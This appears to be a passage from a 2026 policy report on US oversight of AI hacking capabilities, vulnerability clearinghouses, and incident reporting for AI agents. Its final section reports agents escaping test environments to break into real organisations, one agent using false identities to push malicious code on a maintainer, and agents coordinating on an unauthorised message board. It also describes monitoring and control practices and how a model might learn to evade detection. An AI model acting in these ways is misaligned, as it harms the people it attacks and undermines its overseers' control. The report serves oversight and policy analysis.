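Critics on both the right and the left fear favouritism. According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the provision could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. That example seems far-fetched, since the order ties the choice of partners to secure innovation and critical infrastructure. But if both the criteria and the list are secret, outsiders cannot check that officials keep to those purposes.

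The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, in consultation with the directors of the NSA and CISA, publish eligibility criteria based on what an organisation does. They might, for instance, admit any company that runs a regional power grid or maintains widely used software. Publishing the criteria would let a water utility find out whether it was eligible and make an arbitrary refusal easier to recognise, without requiring the government to reveal anything about the classified test.

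### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI sets its own threshold for dangerous hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a published policy on severe risks. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

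Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, has a chapter on the company's preparedness assessment, so readers can argue about whether the definition is sensible and whether Astra meets it. The government has not published an equivalent for its own threshold.

OpenAI's level also takes effect earlier. NDTV Profit notes that a "Critical" model requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's policy can therefore apply to a model that never leaves the company's computers, a case the government's framework doesn't seem to cover.

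OpenAI's policy is public, but OpenAI wrote the definition, decides whether its own models meet it and can change it. It also stands to lose money if its decision delays a product. The NSA has no product to sell, and it can apply one standard to every company that takes part. OpenAI's levels don't apply to Anthropic's and Google's models, which may be as dangerous as Astra.

It is unclear whether the NSA's threshold is higher or lower than OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 more than two months before the company released its first "Critical" model. If the NSA's threshold covers models like GPT-5.6, it is lower than OpenAI's. But officials made that request before the NSA's threshold was due, so the request is weak evidence of where they set the threshold. If the NSA's threshold is lower, a developer whose model falls between the two could truthfully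 tell customers that the model is below "Critical" while the government treats it as a national security matter.

### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to classify the test. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a secret benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Campus Technology adds that detailed attack tests could help malicious groups assess and improve their own systems. Secrecy also protects the test because developers can't train on tasks they haven't seen.

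These reasons apply to the tasks and the flaws behind them, but they don't obviously apply to the rest of the process, such as when the 30 days begin, whether the government can extend them and how a developer can dispute a result. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption and computer hardware. For decades the government has published the key lengths or processor speeds at which those controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company can look up the threshold to learn whether it needs a licence.

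The comparison is limited because an engineer knows the length of an encryption key before building the product, but nobody knows how well a model hacks until someone tests it. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. De Mooy points out that this is a poor measure of danger, since developers can train more efficiently or add abilities later at little cost. She would use such a threshold only to tell developers to expect a review, and would use classified tests to judge the danger.

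She also proposes annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Congress could use them to see whether the process was having any effect, and they would reveal nothing about the tasks. The day before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it would judge models, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days. The order creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

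The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about the NSA's double role. It reads the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outsider in a position to catch a mistake. A badly chosen set of tasks could, like the puzzle threshold of 68%, leave out the model that officials ought to worry about. The NSA also has a reason to set a low threshold, because it wants access to "all" models.

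The federation suggests giving the assessment to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would use up part of a window of at most 30 days. The centres would be well placed to catch technical errors, but because they have contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, they would perhaps be less inclined to tell the NSA that its threshold was too low.

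The Congressional Research Service warned in July that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. Within a month, the framework's narrow criteria had created such a gap by leaving out open-weight models. The service also noted that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would become a target. This is a serious concern, since the NSA's tests with Mythos reportedly found vulnerabilities in classified systems within hours.

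## Passing on the software flaws that models find

The classified test and CAISI's benchmarks provide information about a model, such as how many puzzles it can solve. A flaw that the model finds in a web browser is information about the browser. Companies share both kinds of information with the government, but the two have different uses.

A flaw report helps a software maker fix one product, unlike a benchmark score, which helps an agency predict what attackers will soon be able to do.

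A developer can therefore share a lot of information about software flaws and little about its models' hacking abilities, or the reverse. If Anthropic sent CISA a thousand confirmed flaws, CISA could help get them fixed, but it still wouldn't know whether a novice could have directed the search. A model's high score on ExploitBench doesn't help a hospital decide which of its machines to patch first.

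### From discovery to installation

Suppose a bank uses Claude Mythos Preview to check an open-source library, free code that the bank's website uses to read uploaded pictures. The model reports that an oversized picture can overwrite the computer's memory. Thousands of other organisations use the same library.

The bank's engineers first have to validate the finding, for instance by making an image that crashes the program. False alarms used to make this step slow. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, thinks worrying about them is now a little out of date, because users of Mythos and similar models have become much better at telling real flaws from false ones (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Cybersecurity Dive, 2026).

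Next, the bank tells the library's maintainers, who may be volunteers. Most finders go straight to the maintainers, so no federal agency has to be involved. If the maintainers don't answer, or the flaw affects many companies' products, the bank can use the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a secure website that the CERT Coordination Center runs at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* directs people there. CISA's policy lets it publish a flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact an unresponsive vendor, even if no patch exists. That puts pressure on the vendor to write a patch, but CISA can't force it to.

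The flaw then receives a number in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and NIST copies the entry into its National Vulnerability Database. NIST used to add details such as the flaw's severity and the products it affects, which security teams use to match flaws to their own machines. It now does this for only some flaws, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share information about attacks, blames cuts in staff and money. For the remaining flaws, each organisation has to find the details elsewhere or work them out itself.

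Meanwhile, the maintainers write a patch. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to build an exploit for a newly discovered flaw within minutes. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits. Even a hospital that installs every patch on the day it appears would be exposed for that week.

Finally, everyone who uses the library has to install the patch. CISA sets deadlines for civilian federal agencies, while private companies decide for themselves how quickly to patch. The operators of some custom-built industrial systems can't patch them at all and have to protect them in other ways.

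Reports are delayed when models find flaws faster than people can deal with them. For example, maintainers who receive 15 reports a week and can deal with ten will have 100 waiting after 20 weeks. If they handle reports in order, a new one will then wait ten weeks. A better model makes this worse by finding more flaws. But if six of every 15 reports are duplicates and someone removes them first, the maintainers receive only nine a week and can keep up. This is the best argument for a central body that sorts the reports.

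### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. It was to coordinate the search for flaws so that teams didn't waste effort on the same software, confirm the flaws they found, and help decide which patches came first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could join voluntarily.

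At a Senate hearing the day after the order, Senator Mark Warner said that a purely voluntary arrangement would put the banking system at risk and that an earlier draft had demanded more of industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten the deadline for setting up the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

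The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. It said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise reports of flaws. But a senior official said its administrators were still creating a way to pass the reports on to the people who needed them without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

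In August, CISA described Gold Eagle more modestly, as software that takes in reports of AI-discovered flaws, checks them and removes duplicates within VINCE. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* quotes a CISA release saying that Gold Eagle supplements the disclosure work of companies and volunteers. CISA's description is probably closer to what the clearinghouse does day to day than the White House's talk of "unprecedented" coordination, since it names a specific task and a system that already existed.

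The participants are much harder to identify. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House would describe them only as open-source partners and American critical infrastructure companies. SC Media expected Anthropic to join (*White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). An official told The Record that Gold Eagle would use models such as Mythos, but an agency can use a company's model without the company sharing its own findings.

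Gold Eagle also appears not to have published any results by early December, such as how many reports it had received, how many were new or how many had led to a patch. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the government should set a baseline immediately, or nobody would ever know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

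### Would companies trust it with an unpatched flaw?

Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse that confirmed findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. She is less hopeful about coordinating the search for flaws, because researchers around the world will keep examining whatever software they like. She thinks the government could more realistically stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's searches.

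The CERT Coordination Center may also have too few analysts. Moussouris warns that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review, which would move the queue from the maintainers to the government.

Others object to the government's choice of the Treasury as leader. Researchers and software makers have worked with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center for years but have no such history with the Treasury. The Treasury does have a reason to be involved, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, would rather the government restore CISA's staff and its relationships with industry. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard have also started their own coordination projects, so a company with a flaw to report has several places to take it.

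A store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. A spy who broke into VINCE could learn of exploitable flaws in many products without having to hack each software maker. The danger grows as more organizations take part in the clearinghouse, because more flaws end up in one place.

Companies deciding whether to report a flaw may also worry about what the government will do with it. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, federal agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw they know about or keep it secret for spying and other operations. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* exempts the reports that CISA collects under its disclosure policy, so other agencies can't use the equities process to keep those flaws secret.

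It is less clear what happens to flaws that Gold Eagle's government members find themselves. The order directs the clearinghouse to discover flaws as well as receive them, and the NSA's parent department helps run it. CISA's exemption might not cover a flaw that the NSA found with its own copy of a model. The administration could settle this by promising to disclose everything that passes through Gold Eagle.

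Even with these problems, the government can help in ways that the private projects mostly can't. It knows which industries foreign hackers are trying to break into, and could use this to tell a maintainer which of 100 waiting flaws to fix first. It could also warn a small water utility that a flaw in an obscure library affects its pumps. Lorenc expects people to keep reporting to software makers first and to turn to Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination. That division of work seems sensible, and the clearinghouse could do its part while receiving only a small share of all reports.

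### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

CISA has more control over the last step, installing fixes, at least inside the civilian government. On 10 June, CISA (2026) told agencies in Binding Operational Directive 26-04 to fix high-risk flaws quickly and put off work on lower-risk ones. The directive combines and revises two older ones, one on systems exposed to the internet and one from November 2021 on flaws that attackers were already using.

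CISA linked the change to AI, which was increasing the number of flaws and shortening the time before attackers used them, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. An agency that tries to fix everything at once may spend time on harmless flaws before it fixes a dangerous one.

The directive ranks flaws by risk. A flaw ranks higher if attackers already exploit it, if it gives them a lot of control over the system, if they can automate the attack, and if the affected machine is open to the public internet. Agencies have three days to fix the highest-risk flaws and 14 or 60 days for others, according to OffSeq's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

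Two flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that lets staff connect to their office network remotely, show how the ranking works. *CISA to federal agencies* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA listed both as under attack on Friday 30 October. Agencies had to fix one within three days and check for signs that intruders had already used it, but they had 14 days to fix the other.

This directive, like CISA's others, applies to civilian federal agencies. It doesn't bind their contractors directly, but CISA tells agencies to review the contracts of those that support or run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

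Even a three-day deadline can come too late, because CISA lists a flaw as exploited only after someone has used it. In November, hackers used a flaw in N-able's Mail Assure, an email security service, to break into one of the company's servers. N-able said it fixed the flaw over a weekend. CISA listed it the following Monday evening and gave agencies until Thanksgiving, three days later, as Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of exploited N-able bug as company restores email platform*. A flaw that a model has just found and nobody has used will not be on CISA's list of exploited flaws, so an agency has to judge it by the other criteria.

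Models also make those judgments less reliable. Gazlay's team at CISA, for example, used one to make a fairly minor flaw much more serious. An agency's decision to put off fixing the minor flaw might have been right at first but wrong within the same day. The directive is still better than treating all flaws alike, but agencies need to know quickly when someone finds a more dangerous way to use an old flaw, and they depend on others to tell them.

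### Automated Indicator Sharing and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

One of CISA's earlier sharing programmes, Automated Indicator Sharing, provides a warning for Gold Eagle. It began in 2016 and lets computers exchange signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that sends out malicious software. When a company shares a suspicious address, other members' systems can block it without anyone reading a report.

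The Homeland Security inspector general reported in September 2024 that the programme had shrunk from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators shared fell by 93%. The inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of a plan for recruiting and keeping members that supplied data. An important federal agency had also stopped contributing because of security concerns. A few large contributors had supplied so much of the data that losing one could greatly reduce the volume.

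These figures cover attack indicators from several years ago, so they can't show how AI companies will treat software flaws. A flaw report is also more valuable than a single internet address, which an attacker can change in minutes. But Gold Eagle also relies on voluntary contributions, and a few companies with the best models could supply most of its findings. The number of members would therefore be a poor measure of whether those companies were sending it anything useful.

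The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA founded in 2021, depends more on people talking. Government and company specialists use it to plan for attacks and respond to them together. In January 2025 it published a playbook on AI security, based on two exercises in 2024 with about 150 participants from government, industry and other countries. The playbook explains what a company should tell CISA about an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and what CISA will do with the information.

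A checklist like this can save time in an emergency, because a company doesn't have to work out whom to call and what to say. But the playbook is voluntary and mainly covers attacks on AI systems. It would be more useful to a company whose chatbot had been hacked than to one whose model had found 500 flaws in other people's software. There is no public count of how often companies have used it.

Members also need information from CISA in return. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had sent out fewer alerts over the past year, which he attributed to the same shortages of staff and money that he saw at NIST. If the decline continues, companies will have less reason to keep spending their engineers' time on reports to CISA.

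### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that shares information about an attack may fear a lawsuit from a customer, an investigation by a regulator or an accusation that it colluded with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these fears. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, the act gives liability and antitrust protections to companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government or each other, and helps keep the information confidential.

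Congress set the Act to expire after ten years and let it lapse on 30 September 2025. Since then it has revived the law only through short-term funding bills, and the law has lapsed twice in all (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest extension keeps the law's protections in force until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

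A long renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked one because he wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House's annual defence bill would renew the law through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders in November asking them to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not begun debating its own version.

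The official who introduced Gold Eagle to reporters said it would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. The evidence so far suggests a smaller effect. Daniel hadn't seen much change in how existing members of sharing groups behaved, although he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Automated Indicator Sharing lost more than half its participants while the Act was fully in force, so legal protection evidently isn't enough to keep companies sharing, though it may persuade cautious ones to start.

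Wiley advises Gold Eagle participants to consider whether the Act fully covers what they do there, and says that contracts could fill any gaps. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that without clearer protection, companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet.

The Act's protection of facts about a model's abilities is even more doubtful. The Act clearly covers flaws that a model finds, because the Act's indicators include information needed to describe a security vulnerability. It also clearly covers the method a model uses to get past a particular defence. But a statement that a model completed 28 of 32 steps on a cyber range doesn't describe any particular flaw or attack. A lawyer might appeal to the Act's catch-all category, which covers other attributes of a "cybersecurity threat", but the Act defines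 a threat as an action, and a model that has only been tested hasn't taken one against anybody.

On this reading, the Act would protect a developer that told CISA about a new exploit, but probably not one that told CISA its next model could write such exploits in an hour. The warning about the model might be more useful to CISA, because it would give the agency time to prepare for flaws nobody had found yet. It might also be more awkward for the developer, since a victim's lawyer could later use it to show the company had known about the danger.

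Developers can also get some protection by sharing facts about models through CAISI's agreements or the separate framework under Executive Order 14409, and the order calls for confidentiality terms. But a contract with one agency doesn't give competing developers antitrust protection when they compare their models' abilities with each other.

Daniel says he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he would like Congress to add new ones, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The House bill would add a definition of AI and address its use for cybersecurity. Neither proposal clearly covers the results of capability tests. If Congress wants developers to share those results without fear of a lawsuit, it should probably say so in the law.

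### The cryptographic discoveries of December 2026

A discovery about encryption doesn't fit the usual process, in which the finder of a flaw reports it to the software's maintainer. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Many encryption systems rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, for instance, relies on the difficulty of working out two large prime numbers from their product. A quick way to do that would affect every product that uses RSA, whoever made it.

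In late November or at the very start of December, Anthropic said that unreleased versions of Claude had found a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption. It also said that nobody could currently use the findings for a practical attack. Arab News reported both statements in *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

On 2 December, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some encryption systems in current use. It said these discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, posed a significant threat. In a second statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent AI advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat.

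Late the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Cloudflare and Oracle urged organisations to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. This is newer encryption designed to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers, and NIST publishes the American standards for it. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X, "Yes, we were briefed on something," but said he couldn't give all the details yet.

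On 3 December, Trump administration officials and representatives of six technology companies repeated the milder assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to a White House statement that CNA reported.

The NSA didn't name the companies or the encryption systems, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic's published finding was one of the discoveries or whether there was something more serious. The NSA also didn't say when the companies had told it, and Prince didn't say who had briefed him. According to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026), he said people should assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another widely used method, are vulnerable. His advice is the best available hint about what the companies found, but it doesn't establish that anyone has broken either one.

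The government's two statements can both be true, because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital needs to keep patients' records secret for 20 years and will take four years to change its encryption. Records it encrypts just before the change must stay secret until 24 years from now. If a discovery cuts the likely wait for a working attack from 30 years to 15, the hospital has a serious problem today, although nobody can read its records yet.

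The phrase "immediate and widespread" is also somewhat imprecise. It would be accurate if the threat were immediate for a few systems, or widespread but years away. A bank would prepare differently for each, and it can't tell from the published statements which to expect.

Gold Eagle and Directive 26-04 are not much help here, because RSA has no single maintainer to write a patch and three days is far too short a time to replace encryption across a government department. NIST's standards are the nearest thing to a patch. Some of the work is already done. The technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency said that about 70% of the country's internet traffic had post-quantum protection. The agency advises organisations to complete early migration by January 2031.

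The companies and the government gave the same practical advice on the same day, a real achievement for voluntary sharing among rivals. As with the Five Eyes warning, organisations can reasonably follow the advice without seeing the evidence. But when Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell to a two-year low, the secrecy meant that investors could not judge whether the fall was justified. Even the limited announcement may have helped adversaries, who now know there is something to look for.

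Publishing the full method would let independent cryptographers check it, but could help attackers if someone made it practical. Withholding it for a limited time seems reasonable while the most exposed systems switch to other algorithms. It would be harder to justify withholding the names of the affected algorithms for long, because organisations need them to identify which systems are at risk and decide what to replace first.

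The discoveries also show that the models can find new ways to attack the mathematics behind encryption, an ability that ExploitBench and the British cyber range don't measure.

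## Reporting what AI agents do outside their instructions

When a company tells the government about a software flaw or a model's score on a hacking test, it is describing what the model can find or do. In 2026, officials also needed to hear about what AI agents had done without being asked. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, that let it act as well as write. Over the summer, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

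On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing, handling and reporting such events. The practices are intended for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to a CISA statement quoted by The Vanguard USA.

### What counts as a control incident

The agencies call it a control incident when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that break limits the operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge. These limits can be implicit. For example, an operator who asks an agent to book a flight doesn't have to tell it not to pay with a stranger's card.

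A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review. Suppose a company asks an agent to find flaws in a practice server, and the agent tries to reach a hospital's server instead. The company has had a control incident if the agent gets in, and probably a near-miss if a filter stops it.

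In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system or the information on it is the target. Federal law defines a cybersecurity incident mainly as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. CISA's earlier work on AI also treated systems and information as the targets. One of its 2024 exercises dealt with incidents that endangered an AI system, other systems that depended on it, or the information they held, according to SecurityWeek.

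An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. OpenAI had a control incident when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, and the break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face.

A control incident can also happen without a break-in. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The department processed none of them, and an official said that nobody had compromised its systems (UA.News, *US requires AI companies to report incidents*). But the October guidance lists unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example of a control incident, along with unauthorised payments and the misuse of physical machinery.

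An event can be a control incident even if no one is harmed. In July, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The attempt was probably still a control incident rather than a near-miss, because the agent had already deceived a real person. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against reading these numbers as a failure rate for ordinary products, since the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

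### Why an attacker's hidden instructions don't count

An "uninstructed" action is one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. This excludes actions that result from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document, and the actions of a model with a planted backdoor.

Distinguishing prompt injections from control incidents makes sense because they need different responses. After a prompt injection, investigators look for an attacker, block the hidden instructions and warn other likely targets. After a control incident there is no attacker to find, so they have to examine how the developer trained the agent, what task the developer gave it and which limits failed. If officials counted both together, a rise in prompt injections could be mistaken for evidence that agents were becoming harder to control.

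The distinction helps victims much less, since a company with a damaged database must make the same repairs either way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at Mitiga, a cybersecurity company, calls the exclusion a blind spot. He also points out that the guidance addresses organisations that train or evaluate agents, and that none of the known victims was doing either when an agent reached it. His firm has an interest in the subject, but the observation is fair.

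It can also be hard to tell at first whether an agent was following an attacker's instructions. Participants in a NIST workshop in May warned that ordinary security monitoring may miss both prompt injections and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They added that an AI system can respond differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce what happened. A company that waited to settle the cause before reporting could easily lose weeks, so it would do better to report the event as a possible control incident and correct the label later.

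The definition is also hard to apply when agents instruct each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agent that joined after reading another agent's message was, in a sense, following instructions. The definition covers "one or more" agents, so the sensible reading is that the whole group was the source. Otherwise, only the agent that first proposed the attack would count as the source.

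### The ten practices

The agencies group the ten practices into five stages, and two of the practices deal with preparation. Operators should give each agent only the access its task requires and let it connect only to approved places on the network. They should expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should also have a quick way to stop an agent, practise using it, and start a training run or test only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

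For detection, the agencies recommend that operators define what each agent may do, then monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Agents must not be able to alter the records of their own actions. The agencies also recommend "canaries", decoys placed where no agent should go, so that any contact with one raises an alarm. Because an agent's output could contain an attack on the monitoring system, operators should test their monitors as well as their agents.

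This would be a considerable change for some companies. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain their models during tests. Painter attributed this to the volume of data. Adding human reviewers helps only if software first picks out the few records they should read, and they may never see an event that the software misses.

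When something goes wrong, the two practices on response call for stopping the agent, pausing similar ones and preserving the evidence. The evidence includes the model itself, its logs and the actions that the controls rejected. Rejected actions can show that an agent tried several forbidden routes before one worked. People should verify the key facts, and any AI model that helps check them should come from a different family than the model under investigation, because a closely related model might share the fault.

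The only practice on recovery is to verify containment before restarting. Operators should rebuild from trusted copies and check, for instance by replaying the incident, that their stronger controls would have caught it.

Recovery needs more care when the incident happens during training, because a model learns from whatever the developer rewards or penalises. If the developer penalises only the behaviour its monitors detect, the model might learn to avoid detection instead of keeping to its task. The agencies therefore advise against recovery methods that reinforce the bad behaviour or make it harder to detect.

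The last three practices cover reporting to the affected parties, the government and the public. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST based the whole set on its existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on CAISI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. That is a good basis for containing an agent and preserving evidence. The guidance on reporting is harder to adapt, because the victim of a break-in usually has something to report, but when an AI agent causes the incident, the company running the agent has the most important facts.

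### Who should receive a report

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), NIST's slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange, in several directions, that helps everyone learn, while incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body after a qualifying event. The reports requested in the October practices fall between the two, because a particular event prompts them but they are voluntary.

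The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if it only passed through them to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with their security teams. It should then meet any legal duties to report to CISA or law enforcement. Voluntary reports to CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center about control incidents and near-misses come after that, and should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Finally, the developer should inform the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

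CISA helped write the practices but isn't one of the two recipients of these voluntary reports. It would probably hear about a break-in at a water company through the usual channels, but it might not hear about an agent's failed attempt unless CAISI or the NSA told it. Developers can also contact CISA directly, using its AI playbook (CISA, 2025).

The main federal law on reporting to CISA is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It calls for covered companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, but these deadlines do not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later delayed its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

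Even with a rule in force, the Act would be a poor way to learn about control incidents, because it requires reports from the company that suffers an incident. If an agent broke into a large power company, the power company would have to report it. The agent's developer would have to report only if its own systems had also suffered a serious enough incident. The power company could describe what happened to its computers, but it might not know that an agent was involved and couldn't explain why the agent attacked them.

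Civilian federal agencies already have to report incidents on their own systems to CISA. That duty would cover a break-in at the State Department, but probably not 20 unfinished visa forms. A California law in force since January 2026 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law defines these mainly in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so many control incidents would not count.

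The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created on 4 October, called reporting and repairing such incidents a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, UA.News reports. The task force's statement doesn't itself create a legal duty, and UA.News mentions no penalty or way of checking compliance. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has said that it is considering mandatory reporting. Its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

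The information-sharing act of 2015 may protect part of a voluntary report. A description of an agent's attack on a company probably fits the act's terms better than a test score does, because the attack was harmful. CAISI and the NSA most want an explanation of why the agent left its task, but that fits the terms less well than the description does.

### Three cases from 2026

In all three cases below, the public record leaves out when, or even whether, the developer told a US agency.

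| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer told a government | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | No date on record | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | By 30 July | No date on record | 30 July |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September, to Australia | Later in September |

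OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. The case fits the definition well because Hugging Face was not among the targets OpenAI had told the agents to attack.

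On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

These events are harder to classify. According to TechRadar, the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. If a model attacked only the target named in its task, and that target turned out to be real, the operator had in effect instructed the attack by mistake. If the model looked for other targets, it departed from the task.

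The agencies seem to favour a broad reading, since their examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error had introduced. On that reading, an operator's mistake in setting up a test doesn't excuse what the agent does next. Anthropic would have had good reason to report these events under either reading, because the affected organisations needed to know.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

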